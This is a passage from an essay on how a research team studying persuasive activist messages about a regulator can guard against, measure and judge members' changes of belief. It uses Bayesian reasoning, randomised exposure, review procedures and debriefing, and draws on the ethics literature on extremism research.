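British universities already supervise some research in a similar way. Universities UK's *Oversight of security-sensitive research material in UK universities* recommends that researchers keep material such as terrorist manuals on a dedicated university server. The ethics officers who oversee the server see only document titles and researchers' names. If the police ask about a document, an officer can confirm that it belongs to a declared project and can ask the researcher's supervisor or head of department for more detail. Although the arrangement is meant to protect researchers from suspicion rather than officers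 from persuasion, it lets the officers keep track of the material without reading it.

This kind of review can't show whether a conclusion is right. A reader can follow every rule and still accept a forged inspection record.

The reviewer can judge the reasons themselves from a neutral paraphrase. A third person uses the reader's log to write out the main reasons for and against the claim, and the reviewer records how strong he finds each one before learning what the reader concluded. He sends any questions to the third person instead of discussing them with the reader. This removes the movement's tone and the reader's personal influence, but the paraphrase may leave out the detail that mattered most.

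### Staggering and randomising exposure

A team can also keep some members unexposed by having one person read at a time. After each reader finishes, the others review her work and decide whether anyone else should read the material.

Suppose a team of eight is studying messages so persuasive that each reader has a 50 per cent chance of being converted without good reason. If all eight read at once, the team should expect four converts. If they read in turn and stop after the first conversion, there will be at most one convert, and on average about two people will read the messages. This assumes that the reviewers recognise the conversion when it happens and can distinguish it from a discovery.

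The main drawback is time. If each reader needs three weeks for the messages and two for the review, eight readers in turn take 40 weeks instead of five. Outside events can also make the results harder to interpret. If the regulator admits in week 12 that it lost some records, later readers may become more suspicious for that reason alone. And each new reader leaves one fewer person who can review the work without having read the messages, so the team should decide at the start who will never read them.

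Random assignment deals with outside events better. The team draws lots to choose four members who will read the material while the other four do different work, and all eight report their credence on the same dates. If the readers' average credence rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and the others' rises from 0.10 to 0.18, news or office gossip may account for 0.08 of the readers' increase, and the reading probably caused the remaining 0.22.

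Choosing the readers by lot matters because volunteers may change their minds more or less easily than their colleagues. It also lets researchers calculate how likely a result is to occur by chance. There are 70 ways to choose four people out of eight, so if the reading had no effect, the chance that the four readers would be the four whose credence rose most is 1 in 70, or about 1.4 per cent.

A team that draws lots to decide who reads the material can't assign the reading to its best-qualified members. It can draw only among those who are both willing and competent, which in a team of eight may leave too few for two groups. The comparison between readers and non-readers also weakens if readers repeat the movement's arguments to the others, because both groups may then change their views.

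### Agreeing on a test with an opponent

In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute design a study together. In 2001, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig published one on a common mistake in judging probabilities, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about parts of the interpretation at the end.

For the plant claim, the team might recruit a retired inspector who gives it a credence of 0.02 and a local campaigner who gives it 0.60. Before anyone checks the records, they agree to compare the plant's payroll with the death registry and the regulator's published list of accidents. They also agree that they would be 20 times as likely to find a fatal accident missing from the list if the regulator hid a death as if it didn't. If they find one, the inspector's credence should rise to about 0.29 and the campaigner's to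 about 0.97. They would still disagree, but the inspector could no longer dismiss the claim.

This largely avoids the reviewer's dilemma, because the two sides are checking records and neither has to judge how convincing the messages are. The inspector never needs to read the messages. The method is slower, and it works only for claims that some record could confirm or refute, so it would not settle whether regulators in general are corrupt. The two sides can also share a mistake. For example, if both assume that the payroll lists everyone who worked at the plant, they will miss the death of a subcontractor.

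### What a team of eight can detect

Random assignment lets a team measure the effect of reading, but eight people are too few to detect a small one. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the shift, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the study 80 per cent power, or an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift.

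The average effect of repetition in the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues was 0.37 standard deviations. Detecting a shift of that size takes about 115 people in each group. With four in each group, the smallest detectable shift is about 2.4 standard deviations by an exact calculation. The formula gives about two, which is slightly too low because the groups are so small.

If credences on the team have a standard deviation of 0.10, a shift of 0.37 standard deviations would move a reader from 0.10 to about 0.14, which the team would almost certainly miss. The team would probably notice if all four readers moved from 0.10 to 0.40, a shift of three standard deviations. But if only one reader moved that far, the group's average would rise by 0.075, and the team would probably miss the change if it compared averages, even though it would be obvious from that reader's own answers.

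The team should therefore compare each reader with her own baseline record, which removes the differences between people that existed before the reading. If people's credences on two dates would correlate at 0.9 without any reading, about a dozen readers are enough to detect a shift that would otherwise take 230 people in two groups. The plant team has fewer readers than that, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the news, so the unexposed colleagues remain useful.

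The holder of the records can also ask for credences on several dates before the reading begins, to see how much each reader's answers normally vary. A later answer of 0.20 stands out if a reader's earlier answers ran from 0.08 to 0.12, but not if they ran from 0.05 to 0.25.

With these methods, a small team can catch a conversion but will usually miss drift. Measuring drift would require many teams to pool their results. If 29 teams of eight each assigned four people at random to read similar material, they would have 116 readers and 116 non-readers, enough to detect the shift of 0.37.

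### Ethics committees and extremism research

Most universities already have ethics committees, which review studies they do not conduct and decide whether those studies may go ahead. *Catch 22*, by Whittaker, Pearson and colleagues, examines how these committees handle research on online extremism and terrorism. It uses the same 39 interviews as the report on harms by Pearson and colleagues. Of the researchers interviewed, 26 worked solely at universities, and two-thirds were at an early stage of their careers.

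Only 14 of the 39 said they had taken a project through ethics review. Eleven had done empirical research without having to apply, often because committees did not count reading online material as research on human subjects. Half of the 14 said the review included no questions about their own welfare.

Many interviewees wanted more support but feared that asking for it might stop their research, which is the catch in the paper's title. One in North America kept concerns about her well-being to herself because she expected a committee to tell her "don't do this work". A senior academic in Britain discussed welfare with doctoral students but did not raise it with the university, for fear of ending the project. A doctoral student filled in the forms with a stock answer that named a counselling service he had never used.

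Some experiences were better. One researcher's team already took breaks and held regular meetings, and the committee's questions prompted it to make these arrangements more formal. An interviewee who had received credible death threats said their employer wrote a new policy on welfare and risk as a result.

Whittaker and colleagues interviewed researchers but not the ethics committees, so these findings give only one side of the dispute. They found interviewees by asking each one to suggest others, so people who know one another may have repeated shared complaints. None of their ten core questions mentioned ethics committees, and they chose the topic after noticing that almost everyone had brought it up. The counts may therefore leave out people who had similar experiences but didn't describe them.

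For the plant team, the fear matters even if it is exaggerated, because some readers won't admit to a change of mind if they think doing so will end the project. A reviewer should be able to respond with something milder than cancellation, such as a week's break or a second check of the records.

### Whether guidelines mention changed beliefs

Some British universities recognise that material can change the people who study it. The Open University has a duty under its *Terrorism and extremism-related research policy* to protect researchers from the "possible radicalising effects" of what they view. Durham University's *Policy on Research Involving Terrorist or Violent Extremist Material* has similar wording, and offers support to researchers whose work affects them "emotionally or intellectually".

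The practical measures in both policies are mostly approval, secure storage and training. Durham's also includes guidance on where supervisors and heads of department should take their concerns. Neither policy includes a step for recording what a researcher believes before and after the reading, so a supervisor has to notice any change without that record.

Other documents concentrate on different dangers. One aim of the University of Surrey's *Security-Sensitive Research Procedure* (2025) is to keep research from drawing people into terrorism, but the example risks on its assessment form are data loss, distress, visits to extremist websites and bad publicity. Morrison, Silke and McGowan (2021), in *The Development of the Framework for Research Ethics in Terrorism Studies (FRETS)*, give committees seven questions about researchers' safety, on matters such as disturbing images and training,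 but none about beliefs. *Framing the Problem*, a handbook page for people who work on online extremism, covers trauma, attacks and burnout.

Marwick, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) give the most direct discussion of the fear that researchers will adopt the extreme views they study, in *Risky Research*, a guide from the Association of Internet Researchers. They say they found no evidence, "even anecdotal", that this has happened. They say that most researchers who did take up far-right positions already leaned that way. They consider trauma a much more likely harm.

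They are probably right that trauma is more common. But Kate Starbird's account of team members who began to believe conspiracy theories is anecdotal evidence of something very similar, even if those theories weren't extremist. The material may also affect people who already leaned towards its view, since they may be the easiest to persuade. Without a record of what researchers believed before the reading, nobody can tell how much their views changed afterwards.

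"Radicalisation" is also a very high threshold. Both the Open University and Surrey define it as coming to support terrorism or related extremism. A plant reader who wrongly comes to believe that a regulator hid deaths would not count as radicalised, even though her report might accuse innocent people.

Even a reviewer who checks whether researchers have come to agree with the material would miss some changes in their beliefs. Three of the researchers Pearson and colleagues interviewed worried that their work was gradually eroding their faith in society. A doctoral student who studied misogynist extremism began to wonder whether the men she passed on the street belonged to the groups she was reading about. Her work had changed what she believed about other people, although she had not adopted the groups' views.

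A committee could cover much of this by also asking who will compare the researchers' beliefs before and after the study, and what will happen if those beliefs have changed.

### How review can go wrong

Reviewers who have never read the messages may still share the team's prejudices. If everyone in the office trusts the regulator, that trust can bias even a colleague whom the messages haven't influenced. Ethics committees have a similar weakness. Morrison and colleagues warn that members' political beliefs can influence decisions when a committee doesn't understand the subject. In one case they cite, a board chaired by an expert on how window tinting and defrosters affect drivers blocked a proposal by the terrorism researcher Scott Atran.

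Official guidance in the United States, Britain and Canada allows committees to consult outside experts, and the plant team should consult them too. It could choose one reviewer who initially doubts the movement's claim and another who initially finds it plausible. If both find the same flaw in the reader's reasoning, they are less likely to be repeating a prejudice.

A reviewer with too much power may also suppress a finding that is true but unwelcome. At the University of Surrey, a senior official decides whether a project with significant reputational risks may begin. A researcher can appeal against a refusal only on grounds of procedural irregularity or equality, and the appeal goes to the same official. These rules apply only to starting a project, but a review panel with similar power over publication could block a report that embarrassed its employer.

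The plant team can reduce this danger by letting reviewers advise on the report without giving them control over its publication. Reviewers can delay publication for the four weeks the team has agreed to, but after that they can only attach a written objection to the report. Any appeal goes to someone who didn't make the original decision and has no stake in the regulator's reputation.

The hardest abuse to correct is treating a reader's disagreement as a sign that the material has changed her mind. If she finds a death certificate and says the regulator hid the death, her colleagues can answer that the messages have influenced her, without looking at the certificate. If she argues back, they can take her persistence as further proof.

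Outsiders can make a similar mistake about anyone who handles such material. In 2008, British police arrested Rizwaan Sabir, a Nottingham University postgraduate studying terrorist tactics, after he downloaded an al-Qaeda manual from a US government website. His tutor and supervisor confirmed that the research was legitimate, but police held him for seven days before releasing him without charge. Morrison and colleagues report that he later received £20,000 in an out-of-court settlement.

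The team should agree that a reviewer who suspects contamination may check a claim but may never reject it for that reason. If he rejects one of the reader's reasons, he has to say which fact is wrong or which step doesn't follow. He should also say what evidence would have satisfied him, because if none would have, he wasn't reviewing her reasons.

The team should also review some readers who haven't changed their minds. A reader who stayed at 0.10 may have missed a genuine record, or dismissed it because she disliked the people who sent it. If the team reviews only readers whose views shift towards the movement's, readers will soon learn that they can avoid a review by reporting no such shift.

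## Judging a change of mind after reading

Suppose one of the plant readers initially gave the claim that the regulator hid a death a probability of 0.10 and now gives it 0.90. Her colleagues can learn something from this change before they hear her reasons, but how much depends on how easily the messages convert people.

### What one conversion is worth

A conversion supports a claim only if the material converts people more often when the claim is true than when it is false. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Suppose the messages would convert 60 per cent of readers if the claim were true and 50 per cent if it were false. The ratio is 1.2, and by Bayes' rule the team's credence becomes

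(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.12.

In odds, 1:9 has become 1.2:9. However sincere the reader is, a colleague who knows only that she converted should barely move.

Now suppose the messages would still convert 60 per cent of readers if the claim were true, but only 5 per cent if it were false. The ratio is 12, the odds become 12:9, and the credence rises to about 0.57. The table shows how much the credence depends on the conversion rate for a false claim.

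| Readers converted if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Credence after one conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 2 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 12 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 60 | 0.87 |

Nobody knows this rate for the plant messages. The team could ask other people to read the movement's messages about an earlier accusation that turned out to be false, but that would expose more people, and a few readers would give only a rough figure. If the team thinks 50 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely, it should average them, which gives a rate of 27.5 per cent and a credence of about 0.20. This is much closer to 0.12 than to 0.57 because a conversion is also a sign that the messages convert people whether or not the accusation is true.

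Readers who finish unconvinced are also evidence, which a team will miss if it discusses only its converts. With conversion rates of 60 and 5 per cent, one unmoved reader lowers the credence from 0.10 to about 0.04. If one of four readers converts, and their reactions are independent, the team should end up at about 0.09, slightly below where it started.

### Why a second convert adds less

If a second reader converts, that is probably weaker evidence than the first conversion, because both readers read the same 400 messages and their mistakes are likely to overlap. Suppose that once one reader has converted, a second would convert 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. The second conversion then multiplies the odds by only 1.125, and the credence rises from 0.57 to 0.60. If the readers were instead two witnesses who had each seen something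 for themselves, it would be right to multiply the odds by 12 again, which gives 144:9, or a credence of 0.94.

Adding readers doesn't solve this. In the classic model of a jury, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) proves that when all the jurors judge the same body of evidence, that chance approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

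In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett suggests judging what an extra opinion adds by asking whether you could have predicted it. In his example, Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people go by its strut. Both methods are right 90 per cent of the time. Dawn judges a passing chicken female, and everyone else judges it male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, the chicken is equally likely to be male or female, because once you have heard one of the millions, you can predict what the rest will say.

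The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose view Barnett discusses, thinks an opinion can depend on someone else's and still add support for it. A student who copies a friend's exam answer adds some support for it if he first checks her working or considers whether she is any good at logic. *When experts disagree* (2006) also argues that the principle behind discounting dependent opinions is not true in general. Barnett can accept Lackey's examples, since a student who checks an answer might reject it, so his agreement is harder to predict. A second plant convert who has been to the death registry could have found nothing there, so her agreement is stronger evidence than that of someone who has only read the messages.

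### Briggs's discount for distortion

A reader can estimate before she starts how far to trust the opinion she may end up with. The Reflection principle would have her trust it completely. Briggs subtracts the distortion she expects:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Here Cr₀ is her credence now, Cr₁ is her credence after reading, and Dᵣ is the amount by which she expects a later credence of r to be too high. Briggs defines it as

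Dᵣ = Σ [r − Cr₀(A | W)] × Cr₀(W) / Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r).

Each W is one way the reader could arrive at credence r, and combines a possible body of evidence with the fact that she ends up at r. For each W, she works out how far r exceeds the credence she now thinks would be justified. She then averages these gaps, weighting each by how likely its W is given that she ends up at r.

Suppose the plant reader considers what it would mean to finish reading with a probability of 0.40 for the claim. She thinks there would be a one in three chance that a genuine record had persuaded her, which would justify 0.40, and a two in three chance that repetition and pressure had, which would justify only 0.10. The expected distortion is (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 0.30) = 0.20. Her present probability for the claim, conditional on finishing at 0.40, should therefore be 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

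The discount normally cancels the whole change in the case of the drug that makes people 99 per cent sure they can fly, because taking the drug has no bearing on whether they can. The discount is much smaller in Briggs's version of the Persi example. You are 90 per cent sure that Persi knows how a coin landed, and you will believe him completely even if he is guessing. A guess is right half the time, so he has a 95 per cent chance of being right, and the discount is 0.05.

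The formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability, so a reader has to supply her own estimate of how distorting the messages are. The discount can be negative if she expects the messages to repel her and leave her credence too low. A discount close to zero doesn't mean that her later judgement will be good, because she may expect large errors in both directions that roughly cancel out.

In another version of the example, Persi talks faster when he is guessing. You will believe him anyway, so the discount you should apply beforehand is still 0.05. But a friend who hears him speak can be certain he is right if he answers slowly, and should give his answer a probability of only 0.50 if he answers quickly. The plant reader's discount is likewise an average of good and bad routes, and her colleagues should stop using it once they have looked at her reasons and found out which route she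 took.

### When the origin of a belief matters

The philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" for the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of attacking smoking bans because the Nazis had one. The argument fails because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, which people would have found even if the Nazi party had never existed.

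Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* separates testimony from argument. A liar can give a sound argument even though a liar's word deserves little credit. If the plant reader says, "I've read all of it, and I'm certain", she is offering testimony, and her three weeks of reading propaganda are a good reason to discount it. She is offering an argument if she says that the payroll lists a man in March, that the registry records his death at the plant on 9 March, and that the regulator's list of accidents omits him. Her colleagues can check all three documents, and if she is right about them, her argument doesn't depend on what led her to look.

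They should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, a record from a trustworthy sender raised the credence from 0.10 to 0.67. Multiplying the odds by a further 12 because the reader converted would raise it to 0.96. But if the record is what converted her, her conversion adds no further evidence. *Argument Screens Off Authority* explains that the combined strength of two pieces of evidence can't be calculated from their separate strengths alone.

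A belief's origin matters more when nobody can check the reasons for it directly. *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose advice people trust because they understand how its program searches the possible moves, even though they can't work through those moves themselves. In *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, Klement describes how people can argue from the best explanation of why someone holds a belief to the likely truth of that belief. Anyone who treats the reader's change of mind as evidence for the new belief is arguing this way, and a better explanation of the change can defeat the argument.

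A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by exposing its historical or psychological origins. "You only believe that because you read the messages" is an incomplete debunking argument, because a cause of a belief can also be a good reason for it. *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) gives an example: White believes that Tom's baby is a boy largely because of something he remembers, and that memory may justify the belief. The plant reader may likewise believe the claim because message 212 gave the reference number of a real certificate. To debunk her belief, a colleague has to show that its cause would probably have produced it whether or not the claim was true.

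Almost every belief has some cause that has nothing to do with whether it is true. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where his generation tended to accept a distinction that philosophers trained at Harvard tended to reject. This disturbed him. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) argues that discovering such an influence should lower a person's confidence only if it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. In her main example, you watch a video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters later tell you that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to read the data that way, but they don't know whether you were in that half.

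You can't answer that pet therapy works, so you must have been in the lucky half. That would use the belief in question, and the data you may have misread, as evidence that you read the data correctly. Likewise, the plant reader can't answer that the regulator did hide the deaths, so the messages must have led her to the truth. Her colleagues would make the same mistake if they inferred from their own belief in the regulator's honesty that the messages fooled her, since they too would be using the disputed claim to decide whose judgement to trust.

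Vavova's principle also limits how much the reader has to doubt their own judgment. A friend who remarks that you might both be brains in vats has told you nothing new, but you have a reason to worry if the friend confesses to tossing a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in one. The claim that anyone can be manipulated is like the remark. Learning that half the people who read the movement's last set of messages had come to believe something false would be more like the confession.

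Philosophers call evidence of this second kind higher-order evidence, because it concerns how well someone has handled their other evidence. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, contrasts it with an updated weather forecast, which may change your estimate of the chance of rain without suggesting that you reasoned badly before. Philosophers still disagree about how people should respond to higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses Aisha, who has reached a conclusion but may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement, and raises the possibility that she should keep her belief by one standard and suspend it by another.

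A research team needn't settle this. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi describes grey cases, in which learning where a belief came from is worrying but doesn't justify giving it up. Yarandi argues that the worry can still be a practical reason to do something about it. For the plant reader, that means getting the records checked.

### Tests of a changed mind

While the checks are under way, the team can look at how the reader holds her new belief.

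| Test | What the plant reader does | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain words | Explains the case without the movement's slogans | Little remains except that officials are "complicit" |
| Refutation | Says what finding would lower her credence | She no longer accepts the finding she named before reading |
| Opposing case | Writes the regulator's defence | The regulator's supporters don't recognise it as theirs |
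| Predictions | Says what unopened records will show | She predicts only what everyone already expects |
| Time away | Gives a new credence after two weeks without the messages | It falls sharply although she has learned nothing new |

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these tests can distinguish well-founded changes of mind from unfounded ones, though some have indirect support.

Trying to explain something exposes gaps in understanding. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower after trying to explain how they worked. The plant reader should explain step by step how the regulator hid a death, including who knew and which record they changed. This may not make her less certain of the claim, however. A 2013 experiment found that explaining how a policy would work made people's political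 views more moderate, but Crawford and Ruscio (2021) failed to reproduce that result in three attempts.

The refutation test has the least research behind it, but the baseline record makes it easy to carry out. Before reading, the reader wrote that a complete list of inspections would change her view of whether the regulator had withheld fault reports. If the list arrives and she says the regulator would obviously have faked it, her standard of evidence has changed. She may have a good reason, such as proof that an earlier list was false, so the team should ask her why.

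The evidence about thinking through the opposing case is better. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people to evaluate studies of the death penalty. Some were told to be fair, while others asked themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. The second group was less biased. This suggests the exercise improves judgement, but not that failing it is a sign of manipulation. Some people could never write a fair account of a view they dislike, so the team should ask for the regulator's defence before the reading as well as after, and compare the two.

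Predictions have the strongest evidence behind them, at least as a measure of accuracy. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the best forecasters in one year of forecasting tournaments generally kept their lead in later years. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the reader gives a probability of 0.70 that an unopened payroll file names a worker missing from later files, and an unexposed colleague gives 0.20. If the name is there, the reader scores 0.09 and the colleague scores 0.64. If it isn't, the reader scores 0.49 and the colleague scores 0.04. One good score could be luck, so the team should collect ten or more forecasts. It should leave out predictions that both sides would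 make, such as that the regulator will deny everything.

The results of time away are harder to interpret. The effect of repetition fades over weeks, so a large fall in credence suggests that the belief rested partly on familiarity. But a steady credence is little evidence that the belief is sound, since unfounded beliefs can last for years. Waiting can even strengthen them. *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) pooled experiments in which people received a persuasive message along with a reason to distrust it. Under some conditions the message became more persuasive over time, perhaps because people remembered the argument better than the warning. The team should therefore remind the plant reader who sent the messages before she gives her new figure.

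The team learns more when a reader fails one of these tests than when a reader passes. Suppose 90 per cent of readers with sound reasons would pass a test, and so would 60 per cent of readers who had merely been swayed by the messages. If the team thought both explanations equally likely, a pass would raise the probability of sound reasons from 0.50 to 0.60, while a failure would lower it to 0.20. Even a failure is not direct evidence about the regulator, because people can hold true beliefs for bad reasons.

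### How the team could learn that the movement was right

A team that counts every conversion as damage can never discover that the material was right. This in effect fixes the likelihood ratio at 1, so the credence stays at 0.10 whether one reader converts or all eight do. If the team also rejects any document a convert brings, no evidence the convert finds can change the team's mind. The movement may well do the same by treating everyone who doubts it as a dupe of the regulator.

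People who accuse a chemical company of hiding evidence are sometimes right. In Minamata, Japan, residents blamed waste from the Chisso factory for a disease that crippled and killed people who ate local fish. In 1959 a doctor at the factory's hospital fed the waste to a cat, which developed the disease. The company kept the result secret, and the government didn't officially name the factory as the cause until 1968. A research team that had dismissed everyone persuaded by the residents would have missed the real cause of the disease.

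The best reply is to agree, before anyone reads the messages, on findings that would vindicate the movement. The plant team might list three:

- The death registry confirms a death at the plant that the regulator's accident list omits.
- An independent examiner authenticates an internal memo ordering staff to leave out a death.
- Two witnesses who have never met or read the messages give the same unpublished detail about a death and the order to conceal it.

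The team might judge each of these to be at least 20 times as likely if the regulator hid a death as if it didn't. Any one of them would then raise the odds that it did from 1:9 to at least 20:9, or a credence of about 0.69. This holds regardless of who found it or what her colleagues think of her state of mind.

A list made in advance will leave things out, and an unexpected discovery may be the most important one. If the reader finds something that isn't on the list, a colleague can mix it with three invented findings of a similar kind and give all four to a reviewer who hasn't read the material, without saying which is real. The reviewer estimates how much more likely each finding would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The reviewer has to learn a little about the case, but doesn't have to hear it from the person it persuaded.

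The team can also test its protocol on old disputes. It could collect messages and records from ten accusations that turned out to be true and ten that turned out to be false, then see which ones the protocol would have accepted. If the protocol rejects all 20, it has the fault its critics describe. Passing would be only moderately reassuring. People usually know that an old accusation was true because good evidence eventually surfaced, and the plant team may not get such evidence.

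The same problem arises with the AI personas that Lopez studied. Some of them make reasonable arguments, and an argument isn't wrong just because the text containing it spreads well. But researchers shouldn't relax their precautions because a persona seems kind or sincere. A pattern of text can spread because it holds people's attention or gets them to post it elsewhere, whatever the persona producing it seems to want. Researchers should check a persona's claims and watch what happens to the people who talk to it.

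Under Fantl's argument, if the team already knows that a claim is false, it can treat a reader's new belief in it as a mistake without first reassessing the claim. The team should still check any particular document.

The objection can't be answered completely. If the regulator destroyed every record, the reader may be right but have no evidence, and the team's estimate will stay close to 0.12. A less sceptical team would do better in that case but would also accept many false accusations that rest on equally persuasive messages. The report can at least say that the evidence is missing rather than that nobody died.

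### Debriefing and correction

When the review ends, someone should tell the reader what the checks found, including which of the movement's claims proved true. If the team mentions only the false ones, she will have good reason to distrust the team.

People often keep part of a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them invented scores. Even after the researchers explained that the scores were meaningless, people given high scores still rated their ability more highly than people given low ones. A fuller debriefing, which also described how discredited beliefs persist, generally removed the effect on people's views of themselves. The plant reader's debriefing should also describe how such beliefs persist.

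A correction works better if it replaces the explanation it takes away. In Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), people read reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a cupboard contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still blamed the paint and gas for the fire, but fewer did when they also read about evidence of arson. "There is no record that this worker died" is therefore a weaker correction than "This worker moved to another plant in April, and here is his payslip."

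Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 such studies, with 6,527 participants, and found that corrections did not entirely remove the influence of misinformation, though the remaining influence was small on average. Corrections worked less well when people had met the false claim several times or when time had passed before the correction. Both conditions will usually apply to a plant reader, which is another reason to look up claims on the day she reads them instead of saving the answers for the end.

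Detailed evidence can still change firmly held beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for it. A chatbot then responded to those reasons. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This is encouraging for claims that the team has disproved. For the open question about the regulator, such a chatbot would be another persuader, and the team would have to worry about its effect on the reader's judgement.

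After the debriefing, the person holding the researcher's baseline record asks for her new credence. Suppose a document raised her credence from 0.10 to 0.67 and then turned out to be forged. Without it, she should return to about 0.10. If she stops at 0.50, her odds are still nine times what they were before she read anything, and the record holder should ask what other evidence, if any, accounts for the difference. If she can't name any, the team should leave her estimate out of its conclusion, though it can't make her change her mind.

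### Other work and disclosure

A reader whose belief has grown stronger without good reason should stop reading the messages and move to other work. She should keep her pay, her standing and contact with her colleagues. If the checks support her belief, she should get credit for the discovery, even if the team has already moved her to other work.

The team also has to check the work the researcher did before anyone noticed the change. If she coded 120 messages, a new coder could score a random 30, with some from every week of her work. The new coder shouldn't know why the team wants a second opinion. If the two agree on the first week's messages but not on later ones, the later scores need replacing.

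The published report should say how many people read the messages, what they believed beforehand and what they believed afterwards. The plant team's version might read:

Four people read all 400 messages. Before reading, each gave the claim a probability of about 0.10. Afterwards, two put it at 0.40 and two at 0.10. Two reviewers who had not read the messages checked the records the readers cited and put it at 0.15. We moved one reader to other work and had a second person recode the messages she had coded.

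The statement shouldn't identify the reader, though in a team of eight her colleagues will know who she is. She should see the wording before publication. If she still disagrees with the conclusion, the report should include a short note in which she gives her reasons, with the result of each check beside them.

Disclosure has a drawback, because the regulator could quote the statement to suggest that the movement had infiltrated the team, and the movement could quote it as proof that honest people who read its messages come to agree with it. The team can answer both with the likelihood ratio. Two converts out of four are weak evidence about the regulator unless someone knows how many readers the same messages would have converted if nobody had died.
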